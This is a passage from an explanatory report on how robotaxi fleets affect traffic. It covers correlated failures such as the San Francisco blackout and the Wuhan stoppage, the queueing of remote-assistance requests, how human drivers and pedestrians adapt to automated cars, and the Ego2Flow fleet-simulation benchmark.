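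A city can charge a company for the delay it ignores instead of persuading it to change its objective. In the earlier example with a private road, the fleet sent 400 cars to the public road that 3,000 other drivers used, though the system optimum was 100. Each fleet car there delayed the other drivers by 3,000/200 = 15 minutes in total. If each fleet car had to pay a toll worth 15 minutes, the fleet would do best by sending exactly 100.

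The ordinary marginal-cost toll would fail here. It would charge 15.5 minutes on the public road and 18 on the private one, where the fleet's cars delay only each other. The operator already counts that delay, so the toll would make the operator count it twice and send 450 cars to the public road, more than with no toll.

To set the right toll, a city would need to know which cars belong to the fleet, where they go and how much they slow everyone else. The operator knows the first two, and the city's road sensors can help with the third. This is a practical reason for cities and developers to cooperate, as Psarou recommends.

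## Failures that stop many cars at once

Selfish routing adds delay gradually as a fleet grows, but a fleet can block streets within minutes if many of its cars stop together. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which one fault affects many cars because they share a policy, a server or a support team.

### How correlation changes the worst day

Suppose each of the N cars in a fleet has a probability p of stalling on any given day. On average, N × p cars stall per day, whether or not the stalls are related. The day-to-day spread around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between stalls in any two cars, which is 0 if the cars stall independently and 1 if they always stall together.

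Count each car as 1 if it stalls and 0 if it doesn't. One car's count then has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the fleet's total adds up N of these, plus a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ways to pair one car with another:

variance = N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 800 and ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 80.9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is about nine times as large as it would be if stalls were independent. If p is 1%, the fleet averages 8 stalls a day with or without correlation, but correlation raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 25.

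Very different patterns can produce an average of 8 stalls a day with a correlation of about 0.1. All 800 cars might stall on one day in a thousand, with about 7 unrelated stalls on each of the remaining days. Or about 87 cars might stall on one day in eleven and none on the rest. A city could adapt to 87 stalled cars, but 800 might close much of its centre, so testers need to know how many cars stall on the worst day as well as the correlation.

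Clustering matters because the harm usually grows faster than the number of stalled cars. One stalled car blocks a lane, while several may also block the way round it. If total delay grew with the square of the number of stalls, the correlated fleet would cause about ten times as much delay on average as the independent one, even though both fleets have the same average number of stalls.

These failures don't average out in a larger fleet. If 4,000 cars stalled independently, the expected number of stalls would be 40 a day, with a standard deviation of about 6. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the expected number would still be 40, but the standard deviation would be about 126. In a fleet of 20,000, the size Waymo is aiming for, even a correlation of 0.001 would make the standard deviation about 4.6 times what it would be with independent stalls, and a small pilot could hardly detect a correlation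 that low.

Robotaxis had several failures of this kind between December 2025 and November 2026, with different causes:

| Episode | Cars involved | Outside conditions | Probable shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December | 829 in the area | Power cut, dark traffic lights | Cautious policy, overloaded support staff |
| Wuhan stoppage, March | At least 100 | None reported | Servers or network connection |
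| San Francisco fireworks, July | Dozens | Holiday crowds and gridlock | Possibly dispatching and charging |
| Freeway work zones, April to November | Up to seven in one day | Lane closures | Driving policy |

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits in place for an answer. The assistant gives advice but does not drive the car.

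Waymo (2026) reconstructed the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

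Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights.

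Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at one of those signals, the cars made fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. A test that scored each crossing separately could have rated the policy well, because waiting for confirmation is a safe choice for a single car.

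According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stopped cars also obstructed fire crews called to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a City Hall hearing in March that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

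No one has published an estimate of how much of the evening's congestion the robotaxis caused. Traffic would have been bad even without them because the lights were out, and the city had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, which is the most important figure for such an estimate.

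### How a support desk falls behind

A support desk can cope easily for months and then fall far behind within minutes. In a hypothetical example, an operator has 800 cars on the road and 60 assistants who each take two minutes per request, so together they can clear 1,800 requests an hour. A car that asks for help stands still until it gets an answer.

On an ordinary day, each moving car sends a help request once every two hours. The desk receives about 400 requests an hour and answers nearly all of them immediately. At any moment about 13 cars are stopped.

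In a blackout, each moving car sends six requests for help an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 4,800 requests an hour, but the staff can clear only 1,800. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 300 cars are still moving, because they send 300 × 6 = 1,800 requests an hour. The other 500 cars are stopped, each for 500/1,800 of an hour, or about 17 minutes.

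| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 13 | about 2 minutes |
| 2 | about 50 | about 2 minutes |
| 3 | 200 | about 7 minutes |
| 6 | 500 | about 17 minutes |
| 12 | 650 | about 22 minutes |

The desk keeps up until requests reach about 2.4 an hour, then abruptly falls behind. An operator that looked only at waiting times would have little warning that it was close to the limit. When requests jump to six an hour, more than 300 cars are stopped within ten minutes. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

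The operator could shorten or end the queue in three ways. Doubling the staff would reduce the number of stopped cars from 500 to 200 and the wait to about three minutes. Withdrawing cars would end the queue only when fewer than about 360 were left on the road. Changing the software so that each car requested help twice an hour instead of six times would end the queue with no extra staff.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). Such a ratio can work if cars need help at different times, but it fails when all the cars in a district request the same help at once. A shared policy makes that likely because every copy needs help in the same situations. Waymo had introduced its confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the rule had worked in smaller outages.

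The company has since added an internal alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there receive the reason the lights are off and send fewer requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that a car in such a region may not need to contact an assistant at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This kind of remedy works best in the example above, but it depends on staff noticing the outage and on the message reaching the cars, and a blackout can also disable mobile networks.

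### Waiting for help in a traffic lane

Just after the blackout, several experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo later attributed the stops to the backlog instead. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's account only partly supports that judgement. The desk was overloaded, but the policy had generated the requests and kept the cars stopped at intersections until somebody answered.

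In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to where the cars waited. Under SAE J3016, an industry standard that sorts automated cars into levels, a level 4 car that can't complete its trip must be able to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe that condition has to be. If a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where the system can rely on a person to step in.

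His point also applies to the queue. If each car pulled over to the kerb before waiting, 500 waiting cars would inconvenience their passengers but block far fewer streets. Pulling over isn't always possible at a crowded intersection, and a car that has already started to cross may have nowhere to go.

Before Waymo had explained what happened, Smith also speculated that it was handling the requests in a poor order. Pictures from the evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers the car at the back of such a group spends two minutes without moving any cars, because the car in front has to leave first. To clear the street, Waymo would have to know which cars were blocking others, and Smith notes that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo later told the city that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests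 that its earlier system could have been better.

Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had previously called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and a population that depends on automated cars. Smith argues that local officials should take part because they often know the most about such emergencies and have the least power over the companies. San Francisco's fire department had to deal with the stalled cars, but the state regulates robotaxis and the city can't.

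### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing, TechNode (2026) reported. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. No blackout or other outside emergency was reported.

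The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic and called the police. Local media reported that people were stuck for nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries, though videos online showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

There is little public evidence about the cause. The police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the next day (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). About half an hour after one car stopped, its passenger heard an automated message that mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers and that the driving software itself had not failed. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports both the passenger's account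 and Zhu's.

A fault in a shared server is the most plausible explanation, because it would account for cars stopping at the same time on different roads. A flaw in the driving policy would normally do this only if all the cars met the same trigger at once, such as the unlit traffic lights in San Francisco. A faulty update could also have stopped them, and the police statement does not rule it out.

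Even if the servers failed, the policy determined what the cars did next. Zhu said that cars in this position should ideally pull over to the roadside. The passenger's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency service had responded. A server failure will block the road unless the cars can reach a safe place using only their own sensors, in which case it only interrupts the service.

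China's government responded by suspending new licences for level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported in April that companies could not expand their fleets or start new test projects, and that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. The suspension also covered Pony.ai and WeRide, although the cars that had stopped were Baidu's. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) reports that in August the authorities proposed road-safety legislation with specific responsibilities for automated vehicles and their manufacturers.

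### Gridlock after the fireworks

On 4 July 2026, crowds left San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge fireworks at the same time, and dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the resulting gridlock. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). One resident spent two hours in traffic, and some people got out of their cars to shout at the empty robotaxis.

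The crowd would have caused a jam even without robotaxis, which explains much of this episode. But a fleet's dispatching system can make a jam worse by sending many cars to the same place, and cars that have worked all evening may arrive with little charge left. Long delays then drain many of their batteries at around the same time. Neither problem would appear in a test of one fully charged car. It's unclear from the news accounts how Waymo had dispatched or charged its cars that night, or how many of the stalled cars were carrying passengers, so its share of the blame is uncertain.

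An operator can reduce both risks without changing the driving policy. It can limit how many cars enter the area, require a higher battery charge for trips to big events, and keep empty cars away until the roads clear.

### The same mistake at work zones

The freeway incidents are the clearest case of a fault in the driving policy. Waymo described them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the work zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

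Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in the recall had the defect. When a recall is for a faulty part, often only some of the vehicles have the defect, but a software flaw is present in every car that runs the software, including those that have never encountered the conditions that reveal it.

Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It sent revised software to all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new version was supposed to recognise work zones better and slow down when the car might be in one.

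*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the mistakes continued, with Waymo cars involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two incidents that California cited for its freeway ban. On 5 November, three cars entered the closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, an officer swerved in front of the car that was trying to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280.

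The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. By the end of November, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

If one copy of a driving policy strays into a work zone, the next copy to arrive will see nearly the same cones and signs and may well make the same mistake. A human driver's error is little evidence of what the next driver will do. The operator can prevent some repeats by closing that stretch to its whole fleet after the first error. This would protect only cars that had not yet reached the closure, and a person or an automatic monitor would have to notice the error quickly.

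### One update for every car

A shared policy also has a large advantage, because one repair can reach every car. Waymo's second recall in November came after a car obeyed the hand signals of an officer directing traffic until something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. No city could retrain all its human drivers that quickly. An operator can also take thousands of cars off freeways with one decision, as Waymo did in November.

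A fleet with correlated failures can also have a good average safety record. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was far below that of human drivers through June 2026, a period that includes the blackout. Each crash that a robotaxi avoids also prevents a blocked lane, and the total delay prevented this way could exceed the delay caused that evening. Nobody has published that comparison. It would also have to account for ambulances, which a stalled fleet can delay in many places during the same emergency.

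A fast repair may be incomplete. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop them from passing school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The timing alone doesn't prove the update was useless, since the period after it was much longer than the few weeks in which Waymo had received its earlier citations. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of violations per school bus encountered, before and after.

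Flooding exposed a similar weakness in May 2026, when Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for standing water and then drive into it, according to NHTSA (2026). Later that month it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas (SFist, 2026). This was probably the safest choice, but passengers lost the whole fleet at once. Cities can cope with that while robotaxis carry few of their residents, but it would be harder if many households had given up their cars.

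An update can also introduce a new fault into every car. Operators reduce this risk by releasing software in stages, as Waymo did with the school-bus update. If a new version made each car stall once in every 1,000 days of driving, a fleet of 4,000 would have about four stalls a day. An operator that first installed it in 40 cars would wait 25 days on average for the first stall, so a trial of a few days would probably miss the fault.

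A staged release is even less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in a citywide blackout or a flood, because the trial may end before one happens. The operator has to simulate those conditions or rehearse them. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials to take part. Such a drill would need enough cars, or enough simulated requests from cars, to overload the support desk.

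## How human drivers and pedestrians respond to automated cars

A fleet also changes traffic by changing how people nearby drive and walk. People who encounter cars running the same policy every day learn how those cars behave, and may start to follow them more closely, cut in ahead of them or step out in front of them.

Tests that hold human behaviour fixed can give wrong results because people learn how automated cars behave. Suppose a policy always brakes gently to let in a car from the next lane. At first few drivers know this, and a typical trip includes two cut-ins, each of which delays the car by about 2 seconds. If drivers learn that the car always gives way and cut in 20 times a trip, the delay to it and the cars behind it rises from 4 seconds to 40. A test that replayed recordings from the first month would still predict 4 seconds. The delay curve D(π, p) therefore depends on how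 long people have lived with the fleet as well as on its size.

Most simulations that mix human-driven and automated cars give human drivers the same settings whichever kind of car they are following. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, found only two exceptions. Both assumed, without evidence for the figures, that people leave more room behind an automated car (in one case 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8). Most measurements suggest that people leave less room behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one.

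### Following an automated car

Some of the best street data come from Lyft, which ran 20 automated Ford Fusions in Palo Alto and recorded the traffic around them. Sensors on the roof and bumpers set the cars apart from ordinary ones, according to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024). In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud found that people kept shorter and less variable time headways behind these cars than behind human-driven ones. But some of the recordings of human-driven cars came from other roads. The researchers also had to guess when a driver had recognised the automated car. If the driver's headway changed for no apparent reason, they took that as the moment of recognition. Otherwise, they assumed the driver had known from the start.

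Recordings from Waymo's cars also show people following automated cars slightly more closely than they follow human drivers. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which people kept an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind a Waymo and 2.38 seconds behind a human driver. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He (2023) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to Waymo's recordings and also found that people drove differently behind the automated cars.

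Papers disagree about whether people drive more steadily behind a Waymo. *MetaFollower* (2024) cites an analysis of Waymo's recordings as evidence that they do, while *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites one as evidence that they drive more erratically. Both may be partly right, because a 2022 analysis found that followers' speeds varied more behind a Waymo at low speeds and less at high speeds.

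Shorter headways need not mean that people trust automated cars. *Beyond behavioural change* tests three other explanations on the Lyft data and finds that all three contributed: the two groups of followers were recorded in different driving situations, automated cars vary their driving less, and they drive differently on average. The cause matters for forecasting. If people follow closely because the car ahead is steady, any steady policy should have this effect, but if they do so because they trust automated cars, one widely reported crash could reverse it.

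Experiments can separate these causes better than recordings can. Reddy and colleagues review several:

| Experiment | Could drivers recognise the automated cars? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field test, 2020 | In some runs | Headways changed only when drivers recognised the car: believers in the technology kept shorter ones, sceptics longer ones |
| Field test with nine drivers, 2021 | No | Followers' speed fluctuated about 19% less |
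| Simulator, 2022 | No | Average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main motorway and fell from 2.3 to 1.3 near on-ramps |
| Simulator, 2023 | No | Median headway was 2.09 seconds with no automated cars, 1.70 when they made up half of traffic and 1.35 when they made up all of it |

People can respond to an automated car's driving without knowing that the car is automated, and their responses differ. In the 2022 simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed their behaviour, but not all in the same way.

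Reddy and colleagues tested the effects of a car's appearance and its driving style separately. In a simulator, 47 people each completed four drives among vehicles that looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. The automated style meant constant headways and strict obedience to the speed limit. Each drive ended with the participant following one car through a slow queue. Participants stopped about 1.5 metres closer to that car when it looked automated, while driving style alone had no clear effect. Their time gaps were also 0.45 seconds shorter when the car both looked and drove like an automated one, but that difference could be due to chance.

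Simulator studies can also misrepresent how people drive. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with drivers on real roads, people in simulators brake less, respond more slowly and pay less attention to how fast they are closing on the car ahead.

Even if the 2.23-second figure is right, the effect on a road's capacity would be very small. If automated cars made up 10% of traffic and were mixed in at random, about 9% of all vehicles would be human-driven cars directly behind an automated one. If the drivers of those cars shortened their headways by 0.15 seconds, the lane could carry about 0.6% more cars. The longer gaps that automated cars keep at low speed could easily cancel this gain.

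The effect on safety could be larger. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which the most common crash between an automated and a human-driven car was a human driver hitting the back of a stationary automated car. Drivers who stop closer to automated cars have less room for error when one brakes unexpectedly.

### Changing lanes around a Waymo

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for signs that drivers exploit cautious cars. In Waymo's public motion dataset, they found 706 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of another human. The drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 metres when it was driven by a human. The difference remained when the researchers compared cases in which the car behind was travelling at similar speeds.

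Some drivers may deliberately take gaps in front of a Waymo that they would not risk in front of a human driver. But drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo were going a median of 6.9 kilometres an hour faster than the car behind, compared with 3.8 for those who cut in ahead of a human driver. At 6.9 kilometres an hour, the gap grows by almost 2 metres every second. At those median speeds, the gap ahead of the Waymo would match the gap ahead of the human driver within about two and a half seconds. A driver overtaking a slower car can reasonably accept a smaller gap, whether or not a person is driving that car.

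The most dangerous gaps, those under 5 metres, were less common ahead of a Waymo (9.1%) than ahead of a human driver (14.4%). Measurement error may explain part of this. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that a Waymo measures its own position about ten times more precisely than the positions of cars around it. The recorded gaps between two other cars therefore contain more error, which would produce more very small and very large values. Zhang and colleagues also compared the dataset with helicopter footage of driverless cars in Phoenix and found that the dataset contains too few short headways and too little hard braking.

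A December 2025 study of the same dataset suggests that people treat Waymos slightly better than they treat each other. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers in 7,636 lane changes into two groups, which they labelled cooperative and defective. A cooperative lane-changer moved over slowly and smoothly, and a cooperative follower slowed down. The percentages below come from their counts:

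| Who changed lanes, and ahead of whom | Lane changes | Lane-changer cooperative | Follower cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ahead of human | 5,397 | 57% | 25% |
| Human ahead of Waymo | 1,706 | 61% | 33% |
| Waymo ahead of human | 533 | 69% | 32% |

People changed lanes a little more smoothly ahead of a Waymo than ahead of another person, and they slowed down more often for a Waymo. But the labels don't distinguish followers that slowed out of courtesy from those that had to. Followers in the cooperative group lost an average of 5 metres per second, and braking that much may not have been a choice. The 33% of Waymos that slowed could therefore include many that drivers had cut off. Chung and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of method because the dataset has inaccuracies.

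The team also simulated how this behaviour might evolve if drivers copied neighbours who did better. Cooperation increased whether automated cars made up 20%, 50% or 80% of traffic. This forecast conflicts with the idea that people will learn to exploit cautious cars, but it depends on strong assumptions. The dataset contained no lane changes between two Waymos, so the team assumed that automated cars treat each other as they treat people. The simulated automated cars also copied strategies from one another, whereas in a real fleet the operator decides when the policy changes.

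### The crossing game

Pedestrians have more to gain from a car that always yields. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Today pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, so pedestrians can expect it to stop. Millard-Ball predicts that they will cross in front of such cars at will, slowing the cars down in dense city centres.

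The game can be written as a table of costs in seconds, with invented figures. A crash is as bad for either side as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months:

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car 5 | Pedestrian 10 million, car 10 million |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 10, car 5 | Pedestrian 10, car 0 |

If the pedestrian steps out, the car does best to stop. If the car is going to keep going, the pedestrian does best to wait. The pedestrian's choice therefore depends on the chance that the car will fail to stop:

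| Chance that the car fails to stop | Expected cost of stepping out | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | Wait |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Either |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 second | 10 seconds | Step out |

How pedestrians respond depends heavily on whether they can recognize automated cars. Suppose one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but only one automated car in 10 million. A pedestrian who can't tell them apart should keep waiting until about 99% of cars are automated, while one who can should step out in front of the first automated car. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that Millard-Ball's argument requires people to be able to identify automated cars.

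Stepping out in front of a car can reduce or increase total delay, depending on how many cars are waiting. In the example, it saves the pedestrian 10 seconds and delays the car by 5. If five more cars are waiting behind, the drivers lose 30 seconds in total. On a busy street, 120 separate crossings an hour would block a lane for 10 minutes. A lane that could carry 1,800 cars an hour would then lose about 300, not counting the time cars need to speed up again. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or give the streets over to pedestrians.

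Experiments support one step in this argument. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that people are more willing to cross when a car signals that it will yield. But participants are in no danger from a virtual car, and only seven of the studies in the review (23%) varied how the car drove. These experiments can't show whether people on real streets step out more often once robotaxis are common, so Millard-Ball's scenario is still a prediction.

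Reported incidents also cast doubt on the assumption that the car always yields. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, including some in which Waymo cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Even if that is true, a failure rate of one in a million cancels the pedestrian's benefit from stepping out in the example, and any higher rate makes waiting the better choice. A few well-publicised failures could keep pedestrians cautious.

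### Changing one setting in every car

Street recordings only measure how people behave around one automated car at a time, so the following figures are calculations of how a change to a setting across an operator's whole fleet could spread.

On a road with no room to overtake, one car that obeys the speed limit holds everyone behind it to the limit. Suppose cars travel in groups of ten, and fleet cars are mixed in at random. The last driver in a group is behind at least one fleet car 9% of the time if the fleet makes up 1% of traffic, 37% of the time at 5%, and 87% at 20%. A small fleet can therefore set the pace for many other drivers. In a 30 mile-an-hour zone, a delayed driver who would otherwise have gone 33 loses 11 seconds a mile.

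Testers would have to decide whether to count those 11 seconds as delay. If they measure delay against the speed people choose on an empty road, a fleet that obeys the law looks harmful. Slower traffic could prevent crashes between other cars, a benefit that Waymo's crash comparison would not measure.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars leave at least 2 metres of extra following distance to allow for other cars cutting in. At 50 kilometres an hour, 2 metres adds about 0.14 seconds to a car's headway. If every car always kept this extra distance, a lane that otherwise had 2-second headways would carry about 1,680 cars an hour instead of 1,800. The larger gaps might also invite more drivers to cut in.

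An operator can also make its cars more assertive. Phoenix footage from January 2023 may show such a change. When a traffic light turned green, the driverless cars crossed the line about 2 seconds after the car ahead, sooner than any Waymo in the public dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dataset either is inaccurate or reflects an older, more cautious way of driving. The footage contains only seven such cases, so it is weak evidence. But the gap between cars matters at a busy junction, because a 30-second green light lets through 15 cars at 2-second headways and only 12 at 2.5 seconds.

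Assertiveness also affects what people expect from the next car. If a privately owned car blocks drivers who try to cut in, its owner gains little, because those drivers will probably never meet it again. Drivers blocked by a fleet car, however, will meet other cars from the same fleet. A large operator therefore has a reason to make its cars yield less often, even if blocking a driver makes that trip slightly riskier or less comfortable. A single-vehicle evaluation would include that added risk or discomfort but omit the later trips on which drivers no longer try to cut in. It would also omit the harm to drivers who need to change lanes and can no longer find anyone to let them in.

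## Testing fleet effects in simulation

A simulation can trace the delay curve D(π, p), which gives the total delay at each penetration rate p. Testers fix everything the policy does not control: the roads, the traffic signals, the weather and a list of trips, each with an origin, a destination and a departure time. They assign a share p of the trips to the policy and leave the rest to a model of human driving. After the run, they add up the delay over every trip on the list. Then they repeat the run with the same list at other shares, including p = 0 as a baseline.

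The total has to include cars that are still waiting to enter when the test ends. A simulated car can join the road only when there is space, so a policy that clogs the entrance keeps the waiting cars out of any statistic that covers only cars on the road. Suppose the list has 100 trips. Under policy A, every car enters on time and loses 2 minutes. Under policy B, 60 cars enter on time and lose 1 minute each, while the other 40 wait outside for 20 minutes each. B halves the average delay among cars on the road, but over all 100 trips the average is 2 minutes under A and 8.6 minutes under B.

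### The Ego2Flow benchmark

Ego2Flow, which Dong and colleagues released in November 2026, applies this approach to policies that drive from sensor data. It runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that generates each car's sensor data. The team built maps of parts of Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C., with eight test areas in each city, for a total of 48 scenarios.

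In half the scenarios, cars keep arriving throughout the test. A quarter have a bottleneck that lasts for a set period, and the test continues afterwards to measure how traffic recovers. In the remaining quarter, a separately controlled lead car brakes sharply, and the test records how much the cars behind it slow down.

Every scenario has two versions. In one, all the cars run the policy. In the other, about 30% of trips use it, and the rest use BasicAgent, a simple driver program that comes with CARLA.

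To calculate delay, Ego2Flow compares a car's speed with the free-flow speed for that part of its route:

delay = ∫ (1 − speed / free-flow speed) dt

The integral runs from the requested departure time until the car arrives or the test ends. A car that spends 60 seconds at half the free-flow speed accumulates 30 seconds of delay. A car waiting to enter has a speed of zero, so it accumulates one second of delay per second. The ratio of speeds cannot exceed 1, so a car cannot cancel earlier delay by speeding.

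The disturbance scenarios have their own measure:

peak speed-loss ratio = largest drop in speed among the followers / the leader's drop in speed

If the leader slows from 12 to 8 metres per second and the worst follower slows from 12 to 6, the ratio of the follower's speed drop to the leader's is 1.5. In a string-stable line that starts at a steady speed, this ratio would stay at or below 1.

Six other measures cover throughput, collisions, near-collisions, hard braking, variation in speed and energy use. The benchmark converts each of the eight measures to a score between 0 and 1, and the total is the average of these scores multiplied by 100.

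### What the Ego2Flow scores show

Dong and colleagues tested two rule-based controllers, one using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the other CARLA's built-in Traffic Manager. They also tested three learned policies: LEAD, UniAD and Nvidia's Alpamayo, which combines driving with reasoning in language.

| Controller | Input | Total score | Trips completed | Delay score | Peak speed-loss score |
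|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Simulator state | 71.8 | 89% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Traffic Manager | Simulator state | 64.6 | 81% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| LEAD | Sensors | 54.2 | 56% | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| UniAD | Sensors | 49.2 | 33% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Alpamayo | Sensors | 37.5 | 34% | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The delay score is 60 / (60 + average delay in seconds). If delay were the same in every scenario, IDM's score would mean a delay of about 20 seconds per trip, and Alpamayo's would mean about 72 seconds.

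LEAD does well on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that scores one car at a time, but in Dong and colleagues' comparison it scored almost 18 points lower than a formula from 2000. They conclude that a policy can drive well by itself without producing good traffic. That is plausible, but their comparison can't show that running many copies caused the low scores.

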